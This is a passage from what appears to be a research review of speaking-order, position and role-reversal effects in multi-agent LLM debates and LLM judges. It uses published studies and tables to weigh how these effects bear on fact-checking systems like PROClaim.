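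A 21-point change in influence changed accuracy by only 2.3 points. The influence figure covers about 45% of the questions, so the change amounts to roughly nine questions in a hundred. On some of those, both models' original answers were wrong, so accuracy was the same whichever model prevailed, and on others the weak model had been right.

Even when the strong agent spoke last, the teams scored higher than the strong models alone (66.4% against 62.3%). Xu and colleagues infer that the weak agents can contribute useful information. But the strong agent answered four times in each debate and only once when working alone. The experiment didn't test whether the strong agent would improve by revising its answer privately, so we can't separate the weak agents' contribution from the benefit of answering again.

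### Making an agent less agreeable

Xu and colleagues then kept the strong agent speaking last and tried to restore its influence by changing its personality. They used two of the "Big Five" traits from psychology, agreeableness and extraversion. For low agreeableness, they prompted an agent to challenge flaws in the others' reasoning and to keep its answer unless it met strong counter-evidence. For high agreeableness, they prompted it to accommodate the others and move towards compromise.

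The table shows the changes in percentage points, compared with the same speaking order and no personality prompt.

| Agents with a prompt | Strong agent's influence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Strong agent less agreeable | +9.55 | +1.64 |
| Strong agent more agreeable | −11.07 | −5.13 |
| Weak agents less agreeable | −4.84 | −2.42 |
| Weak agents more agreeable | +3.76 | −0.02 |
| Strong agent less agreeable, weak agents more agreeable | +12.60 | +0.80 |

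The less agreeable side always gained influence, but accuracy did not always change with it. The last combination gave the strong agent the most influence, but improved accuracy only half as much as changing the strong agent alone.

Suppose, for example, that the two models disagree on 100 questions. The strong model is right on 55, the weak model is right on 20, and both are wrong on 25. If the strong agent wins every dispute, its influence is 100% and the team gets 55 questions right. Now suppose the strong agent wins only 60 disputes, including 50 of the 55 on which it is right. The weak agents win the other 40, including 15 of the 20 on which they are right. The strong agent's influence falls to 60%, but the team gets 65 questions right. The team's accuracy depends on which disputes the strong agent wins, and weak agents that give way too easily probably also abandon some of their correct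 answers.

Making the strong agent less agreeable recovered less than half of the influence it lost by speaking last. Having it speak first instead gave it more influence, and accuracy was slightly higher (68.8% against 68.1%). Both remedies require knowing which model is stronger, and in a fact-checking debate even that would not be enough, because the stronger model may have been assigned the wrong side.

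It is also unclear how much of this effect is due to personality, since the prompts told agents directly how readily to change their answers. Xu and colleagues tested a simpler prompt, which named the trait but didn't say how to behave, on one team of Gemini 3 Flash and two copies of GPT-4o-mini. The strong agent's influence was then only about 4 points higher with low agreeableness than with high. With the original prompts, the difference for the same team was 18 points on MMLU-Pro and 21 on GPQA Diamond. The simpler prompt for low agreeableness also didn't improve accuracy, as the team scored 74.2% with it and averaged 74.4% with no personality prompt.

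Oddly, a side lost 3 to 4 points of influence whether its prompt asked for high or low extraversion. Both versions of the prompt described how an agent should express a change of answer, which may have encouraged agents to change theirs. High extraversion generally led to longer justifications, but the extra length did not consistently increase influence.

Disagreeable agents can also do much more harm in other tasks. In *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?*, Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu (2026) prompted whole teams to be "very unkind", "very selfish" and so on. Three of the four models they tested completed about as much of their coding tasks as before. But GPT-4o agents developing research ideas together reached 3.5 milestones instead of 10.5, and GPT-4o buyers and sellers agreed on a price in 1% of negotiations instead of 37%. Keluskar and colleagues attribute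 part of the damage to the hostile adjectives. Telling an agent to demand evidence before changing its answer may therefore be safer than telling it to be unpleasant.

### Why later answers can carry more weight

In *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found an order effect in the opposite direction. They had ten copies of a model answer a question independently. Each copy then read the others' answers as a list and answered again. The researchers used the answer key to rearrange the list, and accuracy was highest when the correct answers came at the end, an arrangement they call "Truth Last".

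On logic puzzles, Truth Last raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B from 41.2% to 64.0%. More capable models gained less. GPT-4o-mini went from 87.2% to 90.4%, and qwen-plus stayed at 94.0%.

The last position helps wrong answers just as much. For each of three logic puzzles, Zhang and colleagues collected 40 correct and 40 incorrect answers from Qwen2.5-7B and had the model read them in different orders. With the correct answers last, accuracy on the three puzzles was 94%, 100% and 78%. With the incorrect answers last, it was 0%, 4% and 2%. Even 20 incorrect answers placed after the 40 correct ones were enough to lower accuracy to 22%, 32% and 8%.

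The two studies probably disagree because their protocols differ, a distinction Xu and colleagues also draw. In the Truth Last experiments, every agent commits to an answer before reading anyone else's. The order changes only where each answer appears in the prompt, and models seem to give more weight to what they read last. In a sequential debate, a late speaker reads the other answers before giving its own, so it may never give the answer it would have reached independently.

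Both effects could operate in the same debate. When the strong agent speaks after the two weak agents, its answer is the most recent one they see. But speaking last gives it little influence if it has already adopted their answer, as it did on the shaft question. To separate the effects, all three agents could answer privately before their answers are revealed in each order.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, had the same models debate everyday dilemmas, answering either simultaneously or in turn. The 1,000 dilemmas came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. When the models answered simultaneously, GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in at most 3.1% of dilemmas. When they answered in turn, the odds that GPT-4.1 would give a particular verdict were about nine times higher for each model that had already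 given it in that round.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed almost no such tendency. When it spoke before GPT-4.1, nearly 90% of debates ended in agreement after one round, compared with about 40% when GPT-4.1 spoke first. DeepSeek-V3.2, one of PROClaim's two advocates, leaned away from earlier verdicts, with odds about half as high. The dilemmas have no official answers, so these results show which models follow which, but not whether following improves a verdict. They also show that changing the protocol or the model can remove most of an order effect.

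Later speakers can have an advantage in sequential discussions too. In *AI Tour Meeting* (2026), three agents planned a trip together, rotating through the speaking positions. When their preferences conflicted, the group accepted proposals from the second and third speakers more often than from the first, probably because later speakers could adapt their proposals to the objections they had heard. Similarly, the second advocate in a fact-checking debate can respond to the opening case, while the first can only anticipate what the opponent will say.

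### Choosing a likely truth

Truth Last isn't usable in practice, because it requires knowing the answer. Zhang and colleagues therefore developed a method, Multi-Agent Debate Consistency, that guesses which answer is true from how many agents agree on it. After each round, it scores every agent by the chance that other agents share its answer:

consistency of agent i = sum, over every other agent k, of P(agent i and agent k give the same answer)

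When each agent has given a single answer, an agent's score is the number of other agents who gave the same one. If four of ten agents answer A, three answer B, two answer C and one answers D, each agent in those groups scores 3, 2, 1 and 0 respectively. The method orders the agents from lowest score to highest, so D comes first in the next round and A comes last.

This effectively gives the most common answer the most influential position, which helps when that answer is right but strengthens the error when it is wrong. Bertalanič and Fortuna found that copies of one model often make the same mistakes, so a high score can reflect a shared error.

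The method improved most results, usually by less than 4 points. The three largest gains were 8.8, 9.2 and 9.6 points, all for small models whose results debate had hurt. In two of those three cases, a majority vote over independent answers, without debate, scored higher than the method, and in the third it came within a point of it. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from undoing harm that debate had caused.

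### Whether early effects last

An advantage from speaking first may fade as a debate goes on. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues (2025) staged debates between a Republican, a Democrat and a neutral agent, all using Llama 3.2. The agents gave opening statements, debated for ten rounds and made closing remarks. Another model, Mistral 7B, rated the attitude in each statement from 1 to 7. The researchers tried all six speaking orders before choosing one for their main experiments.

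Speaking order had a statistically significant effect on average attitudes in the debates about abortion, climate change and gun violence. In the opening statements and first rounds, all three agents leaned further right when the Republican spoke first and further left when the Democrat did. By the closing remarks, attitudes tended to be the same whether a partisan or the neutral agent had opened.

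The ten rounds of argument may be only part of the reason for this convergence. Bandaru and colleagues found that announcing the closing statement could itself change attitudes, and that Republican agents in particular moved towards the Democrats' position. The announcement may have brought out the model's own leanings, regardless of which agent spoke first.

An early effect that fades among the debaters could still influence a judge who reads the whole record, as PROClaim's judges do. PROClaim's first debates are also short, which may leave little time for an early advantage to disappear. In the mirrored debates of Xu and colleagues, the advantage was still large after four rounds.

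The order effect also persisted when agents argued assigned sides of a controversial question. In *Beyond Inefficiency*, Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold (2026) instructed pairs of agents to convince each other on topics such as gambling bans and nuclear weapons, and ran each debate until the two agreed. With Llama 3.1 405B, the side in favour won 69% of the debates it opened and 32% of those its opponent opened. The figures were 66% and 34% for GPT-OSS 120B, and 58% and 38% for Mistral 24B.

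Debaters with a toxic manner also won more often, taking between 60% and 75% of debates depending on the model, whichever side they argued. Because this effect comes from the persona, a role reversal can reveal it only if each model keeps its persona prompt when it switches sides.

### Correcting for order

No fixed correction for speaking order suits every protocol. Giving the opening speaker less weight would have helped the weaker model's opponents in some of these debates and hurt them in others, depending on when the stronger model spoke. Putting the answer most likely to be true last helps when agents read a list of finished answers, but in a sequential debate it could silence the agent that holds that answer. A developer needs to test the system in both orders on questions with known answers, using the models that will run in practice.

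Having agents speak simultaneously removes the advantage of answering first. Motger and colleagues note that it reduces ordering bias but makes conflicting or redundant answers harder to reconcile. Simultaneous speaking also leaves the problem that Zhang and colleagues found, because each agent still has to read the answers in some order. Showing each agent the answers in a different random order would stop one answer from always having the best position.

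Zhang and colleagues recommend switching roles and testing models for sensitivity to position. They also warn that in a simulated court where the defendant speaks after the plaintiff, the judge may consistently favour the defendant. In PROClaim, such a bias would favour the refuting side in both debates, because that side still speaks second after the roles are reversed.

None of these experiments tested advocates arguing fixed sides of a factual claim before a separate judge. This limits how far their results apply to fact-checking, particularly the finding that a strong agent loses influence when it speaks last. The agent loses influence largely because it adopts an earlier speaker's answer, which an advocate with a fixed side is not supposed to do. The tendency to favour whatever comes last in a prompt could apply more directly, since a judge also reads one side's case after the other's.

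## Judges who hear the same two cases in reverse order

An experimenter can test the judge separately from the advocates by giving it the same two cases in the opposite order. The advocates' words stay the same, so a changed verdict must come from the order or from the judge's variation between runs. This test dates from 2023, when *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* applied it to models comparing two chatbot answers. GPT-4 tended to favour the first answer and ChatGPT the second, and GPT-4 changed its verdict after the swap more often when its scores for the two answers were close.

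### Legal arguments in both orders

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, ran the test on 15 legal cases from the United States, Ireland, and England and Wales. In every case the appeal judges had disagreed with one another, so there was no agreed right answer. GPT-4o argued for one party and GPT-5.1 for the other. A judge model read the facts, the legal question and both arguments, then named the winner. It later decided the same case with the parties and their arguments in reverse order.

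Across 20 judge set-ups (models under different reasoning settings), reversing the order of the cases changed the winner in 11.2% to 57.8% of trials. Han and colleagues found a lower rate, 6%, when they reversed speaking order in Debate-to-Detect. The difference is probably due in part to the legal cases having been chosen to be hard.

A judge can change its verdict because it steadily prefers one position or because its decisions are unstable. Let f be the share of trials in which the party listed first wins in both orders, and s the share in which the party listed second does. In the remaining trials the same party wins both times, once from each position. This gives

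share of trials in which the winner changes = f + s

share of all decisions won by the party listed first = ½ + (f − s)/2

Suttle and Lillis report both shares, so f and s can be worked out.

| Judge | Winner changed | First position won twice (f) | Second position won twice (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.2% | 6.9% | 4.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no thinking | 23.3% | 2.6% | 20.7% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 35.4% | 3.0% | 32.4% |
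| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 57.8% | 30.2% | 27.6% |

Almost all of Mistral Small's changed verdicts favoured whichever party came second. GPT-5-nano changed its verdict more often, in 57.8% of trials, but its changes favoured neither position overall. With about 116 trials per judge, that rate isn't clearly different from the 50% expected if the judge tossed a coin.

Suttle and Lillis count eight set-ups with a statistically significant preference for one position, but their table shows only seven. They count Gemini 3 Pro as the eighth, but this test used Gemini 3.1 Pro instead, which chose the first party only 51.3% of the time.

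With minimal reasoning, GPT-5-nano's decisions depended less on which advocate had written which argument than those of almost any other judge. This could be mistaken for independence, but its decisions were unstable. When it read a single argument against its own earlier decision, it changed that decision in 82% of trials. Suttle and Lillis infer that such small models are easy to persuade but poor at telling a stronger argument from a weaker one.

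Some common measures miss this problem. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from one half for 21 judges, and found values from 0.002 to 0.192. GPT-5-nano would score 0.013 on that measure and look almost unbiased. *BayesJudge* (2026) counts bias toward the first position and bias toward the second separately. Claude Haiku 4.5's answer depended on the order in 908 comparisons. It chose the second position both times in 794 of them and the first position both times in one.

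### Comparing a reversal with a plain rerun

To check that the order was responsible, Suttle and Lillis also had the models decide each case repeatedly without any arguments. The models gave their most common answer 71% to 97% of the time. The researchers conclude that reversing the order usually matters much more than the ordinary variation between repeated decisions.

Ordinary variation between runs could explain the verdict changes seen after reversing the order in five of the set-ups. One of these was GPT-5.1 with low reasoning, which gave its usual answer 89% of the time. A judge with that consistency can disagree with itself in up to 2 × 0.89 × 0.11, or 19.6%, of pairs of runs, and reversing the order changed GPT-5.1's verdict in only 13.8% of trials. Ordinary variation cannot explain the changes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its larger thinking budget, which could disagree with itself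 in at most 5.8% of pairs but changed its verdict in 18.1% of trials. These limits assume that a judge is equally stable with and without arguments to read.

A better control is to repeat the complete prompt unchanged, as Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) did in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*. Four models summarized 200 science articles from *The Guardian* at nearly equal length. Each of four judges then compared all 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders. When the judges had to pick a winner, swapping the summaries changed their choice in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and on whether the article came before or after the summaries.

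On a subset of 50 articles, with the summaries placed before the article in the prompt, rerunning the same prompt changed 1.6% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts. Swapping the summaries changed 45% to 47%, so nearly all of those changes came from the order. For GPT-OSS-120b, rerunning changed 14.9% and swapping changed 21% to 26%, so more than half of the changes after swapping could be variation between runs.

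The reruns also show that a repeatable order effect can favour different positions in different pairs. On the full set in this layout, GPT-4o-mini chose whichever summary came second in both orders in 35.8% of pairs, and whichever came first in 10.2%. Random variation is too small to account for the 10.2%, so the order apparently helped the first summary in some pairs and the second in others. Some of GPT-5-nano's changes on the legal cases may also be repeatable order effects that favour different positions in different cases.

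A judge's preference for the first or second position, even a strong one, can depend on the prompt's layout. When the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose whichever summary came first in both orders for 52.3% of pairs, and whichever came second in both orders for only 1.0%. When the article came after the summaries, the figures were 7.2% and 25.5%. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. If fact-checking judges behave similarly, moving the evidence from before the two cases to after them could change which side benefits.

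### What allowing a tie changes

Zarei and colleagues repeated the comparison with "Equal" as a third possible answer. Each pair of summaries then has one of four outcomes:

- **Consistent choice:** the same summary wins in both orders.
- **Strict reversal:** the same position wins in both orders, so the winning summary changes.
- **Disagreement involving a tie:** the judge picks a winner in one order and answers "Equal" in the other.
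- **Stable abstention:** the judge answers "Equal" in both orders.

Strict reversals and disagreements involving a tie both count as order disagreement. The table gives the results with the article placed first.

| Judge | Reversals without a tie option | Reversals with it | Tie in one order | Tie in both | Same winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 28.0% | 24.0% | 13.7% | 5.3% | 57.1% |
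| GPT-5-mini | 27.1% | 12.8% | 26.4% | 12.6% | 48.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 25.2% | 14.3% | 24.2% | 8.1% | 53.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 53.2% | 69.8% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 30.2% |

The option to call a tie halved GPT-5-mini's strict reversals, but the model often called a tie in only one order, which raised its total disagreement from 27.1% to 39.2%. Total disagreement rose in six of the eight combinations of judge and layout. DeepSeek-V3.1 called a tie in only one of its 1,200 pairs, yet its reversals rose by more than 16 points, so the changed instructions alone affected its choices.

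Allowing ties reduced disagreement more when the judges first assessed each summary separately in writing and then compared the two on four criteria, such as factual consistency and fluency. Total disagreement was 44% to 65% lower than when they judged on the same criteria without ties or written assessments. But the judges answered "Equal" in both orders in 51% to 67% of comparisons and chose the same winner twice in only 9% to 29%. A low rate of disagreement can therefore mean that a judge rarely picks a winner. The study also had no human ratings to compare the consistent choices with, so it does not show whether they were right.

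If a judge in claim verification changes its verdict when the order of the cases is reversed, the effect on the score depends on how the system counts neutral answers. PROClaim counts "inconclusive" as "supported", so its scoring would hide a switch between those two answers.

### Human judges

People may be sensitive to order too. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), one model accused the culprit in a detective story and another accused an innocent suspect. Participants read only the debate, then chose which accusation was right. Of the 72 people who read a debate without deliberate manipulation, 32 saw the true side speak first and 40 saw it speak second. In the first group 75% chose correctly, compared with 32% in the second.

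This gap is probably not all due to order, because nobody judged the same story in both orders. The true side always spoke first in two of the four stories and second in the other two. Across the whole study, participants who explained their choice were right 72% and 66% of the time on the stories where the true side spoke first, and 51% and 29% of the time on the others. The stories where the true side spoke second may have been harder. Six language models that read the same four unmanipulated debates were right in five of 12 verdicts when the true side spoke first and eight of 12 when it spoke second, which is slight evidence against this explanation. But those numbers are very small, and stories that are hard for people may be easier for models.

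Speaking order may also have affected what each side wrote. Carro and colleagues' design would avoid both problems, because the two sides write simultaneously and judges see every debate in both orders.

### Judging each debate record in both orders

If PROClaim's judges read the supporting case first in both records, role reversal doesn't change how the order affects them. A judge that favours the case it reads last, as Mistral Small did, would lean against the claim both times, so both debates could end in the same wrong verdict.

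An unstable judge causes the opposite problem. If its decisions were nearly random, about half of its verdicts would differ between the two records even if exchanging the advocates had no effect. An operator might then blame the advocates for changes that came from the judge.

To correct for reading order, each judge reads each of the two records twice, once with the supporting case first and once with the refuting case first. In the additive model, averaging the resulting four judgments removes the effect of the debating models and any constant effect of reading order. It doesn't remove any effect that speaking order had on what the advocates wrote. Averaging reduces random variation only slowly, so an unstable judge needs to be run more times or, better, replaced.

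A system that records only verdicts needs a rule for cases where the two orders produce different ones. *From Generation to Judgment* (2024) describes the usual rule, which is to call the comparison a tie. This would suit PROClaim poorly if the tie became an "inconclusive" vote, because sensitivity to order would then count in favour of the claim. Sending such claims to a person would avoid this. Agreement between the two orders is also weak evidence when the judge is unstable, since a judge that chose at random between two equally likely verdicts would agree with itself half the time.

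PROClaim would use moderately more tokens. Its three judges would make 12 separate judgments per claim instead of three combined ones. Removing two judges saved about 15,000 tokens, so one judge uses roughly 7,500 to read both records. If reading a single record takes between half as many tokens and the same number, the change would add about 22,500 to 67,500 tokens to the present 210,900. For comparison, the second debate adds about 63,600.

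Reversing the order of a finished record can make it harder to follow, because a rebuttal may then come before the argument it answers. Grouping each side's speeches together makes the swap easy but doesn't solve this problem. Advocates could instead write their speeches simultaneously, though each reply would then come one round late.

Judges still need to read a case in both orders when they discuss it. In *Judging with Many Minds*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) paired a judge with a critic whose prompt encouraged disagreement. Alone, the judge gave the same verdict in both orders for 77.2% of pairs of chatbot answers. After one exchange with the critic, that fell to between 59.4% and 75.4%, depending on the critic model, and two more rounds recovered little of the loss. Without repeat runs in the same order, it is unclear whether the discussion strengthened a preference for the answer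 in one position or only made the verdicts less stable.

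## Adding roles compared with asking one model several times

Reversing the roles requires a second debate. A system could instead use the same tokens to ask one model the same question several times. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* compared such options on 300 claims from AVeriTeC, the dataset of professionally fact-checked claims that He and colleagues used to test DebateCV.

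Every procedure received the same evidence for a claim, usually eight passages, and could not search for more. Some passages were notes that AVeriTeC's annotators had written about the claim, and the rest were notes about other claims on similar topics. The correct verdict was "supported" for 105 claims, "refuted" for 105, "not enough information" for 45 and "conflicting evidence" for 45. Always giving the same verdict, whatever the claim, would therefore score at most 35%.

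### How the Tribunal reaches a verdict

The study's multi-role procedure, called a Tribunal, works in four steps:

1. An advocate looks for the strongest case the evidence allows. A challenger, which does not see the advocate's reply, looks for counter-evidence and missing qualifications. Both propose findings, each made up of quotations and a label saying whether they support or refute the claim.
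2. A program discards any quotation that doesn't appear word for word in the passage it cites.
3. An auditor reads the remaining quotations and decides what they show. It does not see who proposed them or which label they carried.
4. The program admits a finding if the auditor's reading matches the proposer's label and the finding passes some fixed rules. If the admitted findings all point the same way, that becomes the verdict, which the study calls a certificate. If the program admits none, the Tribunal abstains.

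The advocate and challenger have no assigned sides and may each propose support or refutation, so exchanging them would not be a role reversal in the sense used for PROClaim. The auditor also receives no speeches or titles, so these can't bias it toward a side.

### Correct verdicts at a similar cost

The table gives the results when one small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, filled every role. In the vote of five, the judge read the passages in a different order each time. The last row uses the Tribunal's verdict whenever it issues a certificate and the single judge's verdict otherwise.

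| Procedure | Correct of 300 | Difference from one judge, in points (95% interval) | Tokens per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 186 | – | 3,754 |
| Vote of five | 196 | +3.3 (0.3 to 6.7) | 18,678 |
| Tribunal alone | 164 | −7.3 (−12.7 to −2.0) | 17,244 |
| Judge with Tribunal certificates | 195 | +3.0 (0.0 to 6.0) | about 21,000 |

The Tribunal lost to the single judge because it abstained too often. When it did decide, it was more accurate than the judge. It issued 166 certificates, of which 130 were correct, while the judge was right on 121 of the same claims. The Tribunal abstained on another 132 claims. Counting those abstentions as "not enough information" made it right on 34 of them, while the judge was right on 63. The Tribunal's hearing failed on the remaining two claims, and the judge was right on both.

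Some abstentions had little to do with the evidence. For the claim that tourism forms 24% of Kenya's GDP, the packet contained three figures between 8.2% and 10.9%. Three judges of different sizes correctly refuted the claim. In one hearing, both proposers quoted the figures and the auditor agreed that the figures refuted the claim. But a rule requires the claim to state the period of a numerical comparison, and this claim states none, so the program blocked the finding. All six versions of the Tribunal abstained.

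Letting certificates replace the judge's verdicts corrected 16 wrong verdicts and made seven correct ones wrong. The result was almost the same as the vote's, at a similar cost. Unlike the vote, the Tribunal provides quotations that a person can check, but a correct certificate can still rest on a bad argument. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, certificates corrected three of the judge's verdicts, two of them through faulty reasoning.

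A larger judge, Qwen 3.5 27B, did no better. It got only 156 claims right, mainly because it answered "not enough information" on 151 claims, compared with 93 for the 9B model. One claim named two men jailed for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the crime and the sentence but not the names, so the larger model answered "not enough information", while the smaller one correctly answered "supported". The researchers had developed the prompt with the 9B model, and a different prompt might help the larger one.

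### How often a verdict changes anyway

The vote of five also shows how often verdicts change when the models don't exchange roles. Between the single judge and the vote, the verdicts on 24 claims (8%) changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong. This is the noise level to compare any other change against.

A flip rate, though, also counts changes from one wrong verdict to another. Excluding four claims on which the single judge gave no usable reply, the verdict differed on 36 of 296 claims, or about 12%. Of these, 23 changed in correctness and 13 moved between wrong verdicts. Two single readings would probably differ more often, because a majority of five varies less than one reading.

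If reversing the roles changed the verdict on 12% of claims, that would be weak evidence that the advocates mattered, because shuffling the passages can change as many verdicts. Repeated debates used as a control should therefore vary the order of the evidence as much as the reversed debates do.

The study tested something close to one part of a role reversal by changing the model that proposed findings while keeping the auditor the same. This changed whether the verdict was correct for 8% to 10% of claims, about as many as reordering the passages did. Changing the size of the auditor affected 19% to 20% of claims.

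Hearings with the same auditor ended the same way on 85% to 95% of claims, even when the challenger was Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, which got only 99 claims right as a judge. In Debate-to-Detect, too, replacing the model at the judging stage had the largest effect. But advocates may have more influence in PROClaim, because its judges read whole speeches, while the Tribunal's auditor sees only quotations.

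### Errors that the roles share

In the earlier experiment, the 9B model filled every role and the Tribunal could search archived web pages. On the second of two sets of 100 claims, the Tribunal issued 50 certificates, 22 of them wrong. The single judge was wrong on half of those 50 claims, including all 22 that the Tribunal got wrong. If their errors were independent, only about 11 would have overlapped, so the roles apparently added few independent judgments.

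The researchers measured error consistency on the 300 claims. It is 0 when two procedures err on the same claims only as often as would be expected from their accuracies, and 1 when they err on exactly the same claims. With the 9B model in every role, the error consistency between the Tribunal and the single judge was 0.65.

Using an auditor from another model family did not help. When Qwen 27B both proposed and audited the findings, the error consistency with the Qwen 27B judge was 0.43. With Google's Gemma 4 31B as the auditor, it was 0.54, though the intervals overlap. On claims the judge got wrong, 24 of 52 certificates were wrong with the Qwen auditor and 32 of 59 with the Gemma auditor.

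Similarities in the judges' errors help explain this. The Qwen 27B and Gemma judges had an error consistency of 0.78, higher than the 0.52 between the two sizes of Qwen. When Qwen 27B and Gemma were both wrong, they gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of 124 claims. Much of this similarity probably comes from a shared tendency to answer "not enough information", which made up about 80% of Qwen 27B's wrong verdicts and 73% of Gemma's.

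The certificates that helped most came from two models in the same family, with Qwen 27B proposing and Qwen 9B auditing. Their error consistency with the Qwen 27B judge was only 0.34, and they raised that judge from 156 correct verdicts to 186, but the 9B judge reached 186 alone with a single reading. Measuring models' errors on claims with known labels is therefore a better way to choose them than picking models from different companies.

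### Deciding without the evidence

In another test, the researchers removed the annotators' notes about each claim, leaving only passages written for other claims. The 9B judge still answered "supported", "refuted" or "conflicting evidence" on 43 of 300 claims, and the 27B judge on 21. The Tribunal issued 38 certificates with the 9B model in every role, and 25 when Qwen 27B was the auditor. Between 63% and 81% of these verdicts matched the correct label, so some passages may have been relevant, or the models may have memorized the answers.

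Others were plainly mistakes. For the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals, one passage was about an unrelated story from a prank website called React 365. The advocate and challenger both quoted it as refuting the claim, and the 9B auditor agreed. The quotation was genuine, so the program issued a certificate. Swapping the advocate and the challenger could not have exposed this error, because both had made it. The 27B auditor rejected the same quotation.

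### Debate and voting in other tasks

Debate has also shown little or no advantage over voting in tasks other than claim verification. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, tested 23 small models on mathematics and multiple-choice questions. Three agents debating for three rounds give nine answers, so they compared each debate with a vote over nine independent answers. Debate averaged 84.4% and voting 84.8%, compared with 80.4% for a single answer. Debate used 3.4 times as many tokens as voting because the agents read one another's answers.

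Mixing models didn't change the result. Across 80 teams of three different models, debate scored 1.04 points lower than a vote among the same models (95% interval 0.52 to 1.61). Giving the agents distinct personas lowered the average from 84.4% to 81.9%. Three nearly identical personas lowered it further, so the drop seems to come from adopting a persona rather than from the differences between personas.

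Ferreira and colleagues also found a technical fault that can make debate look worse than it is. Some debates exceeded the models' input limit, and the agents returned empty answers. In one set of comparisons, debate appeared to trail voting by 1.84 points, but the gap shrank to 0.06 after the researchers fixed the fault. A judge that reads the records of two debates could exceed the same limit.

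A small average difference can also result from many gains and losses that cancel out. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) found this pattern when debate and voting had the same limit on computation, with debate only slightly ahead on average.

### When debate can beat a vote

A vote fails when most agents are wrong, even if one of them has the right answer. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, argue that debate can help in such cases if the final step recognises the minority's answer. They divide the gain over a vote into three parts:

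gain = H × R + N × I − V × L

Here H is the share of questions on which at least one agent has the right answer but the vote is wrong, and R is the share of those that debate corrects. N is the share of questions on which no agent starts with the right answer, and I is the share of those that debate gets right. V is the share of questions that the vote gets right, and L is the share of those that debate gets wrong.

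In one test, four slightly altered copies of Qwen3-4B answered 300 exam questions. Their initial vote was right on 217, and at least one copy had the right answer on another 35. After debating, the group got 16 of those 35 right, as well as two that no copy had initially got right, but got six wrong that the vote had got right. The total rose by 12, to 229.

The equation applies differently to a debate with fixed sides. If a claim is either true or false, one advocate always argues for the correct verdict, so the gain depends mainly on whether the judge recognises the better case. Swapping the advocates does not improve the judge's ability to do this.

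Zhao and colleagues found some evidence that models can recognise better reasoning. They compared correct and incorrect explanations of equal length, with every mention of the answer removed. Models gave the right answer a higher probability, relative to the wrong ones, after reading the correct explanation. On one set of mathematics problems, however, debate using another model, OLMo 3 7B, lowered accuracy even though some agents had right answers that had not won the vote.

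Zhao and colleagues' comparison of debate with voting at an equal budget is less persuasive. With Qwen3-4B, ordinary debate averaged 74.8% across eight sets of questions, and a vote over 20 answers averaged 71.6%. Most of this 3.2-point lead came from one set of 60 questions on morality, where debate scored 50% and the vote 30%. Without that set, the lead falls to 0.8 points. Zhao and colleagues do not conclude that debate is generally better than voting.

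### What the debaters try to do

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, attribute debate's failures to the agents' goals. Agents try to win in competitive debates, where they are assigned answers, and to agree in consensus-seeking ones. Their collaborative version still has each agent defend an answer, but asks it to quote evidence, accept the other agent's correct points and name a possible flaw in its own argument.

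Chen and colleagues prove that competition does not guarantee any improvement in the worst case. If a debater gains only by winning, it may send the same messages whether its side is true or false, in which case a judge can learn nothing from them. They note that this result, which shows only what can happen, is compatible with experiments in which competitive debate helped.

One task was to detect errors in GPT-4's fact-checking answers. The table shows the F2 score, which penalises missed errors more than false alarms, averaged over ten runs. GPT-4o-mini scored 78.7 alone and Llama 3.1 70B scored 82.3.

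| Debate between the two models | GPT-4o-mini listed first and judging | Llama 3.1 listed first and judging |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive | 63.8 | 74.4 |
| Consensus-seeking | 83.4 | 85.3 |
| Collaborative | 85.1 | 86.5 |

Both the judge and the order of the debaters change between the two columns, so the comparison does not isolate role reversal. The 10.6-point difference in competitive debate could come from either change.

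The F2 score also makes these results hard to interpret. About 63% of GPT-4's answers contained an error, so a program that always reported an error would score about 89, higher than anything in the table. On the more balanced F1 score, collaborative debate beat a simple vote in three of six ordered pairings of models on this task and lost in the other three, with each pairing run once.

Collaborative debate had a higher average F2 score across the three error-detection tasks than voting with the same number of model calls. The benefit depended on using different models. When two copies of GPT-4o-mini debated, even the collaborative version scored below a single GPT-4o-mini.

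None of these studies tests a role reversal. The AVeriTeC packets would suit such a test because neither advocate could find new documents in the second debate. An experimenter could compare reversed debates, repeated debates and extra readings by the judge, all at the same cost. Even 300 claims might be too few. If 8% of claims change in correctness, a sample of that size can reliably detect only differences of about 4.6 points or more, and PROClaim reported a gain of 4.2 points from the reversal.

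## What agreement between two debates says about a verdict

A debate can be "consistent" after a swap in several senses, because researchers have exchanged different things and then compared different results.

| Study | What changed | What stayed the same | What the researchers compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chowdhury and colleagues | Which model argued each side | Speaking order, titles, opening exhibits | Each advocate's arguments |
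| Han and colleagues, order test | Which side opened | Model, titles | Scores and verdicts |
| Han and colleagues, title test | The sides' titles | Model, speaking order | Scores and verdicts |
| Rahman and colleagues | Whether the correct side opened | The debaters' model | Judges' accuracy |
| Mester | Which model was Debater A | Questions, judge | Win rates |
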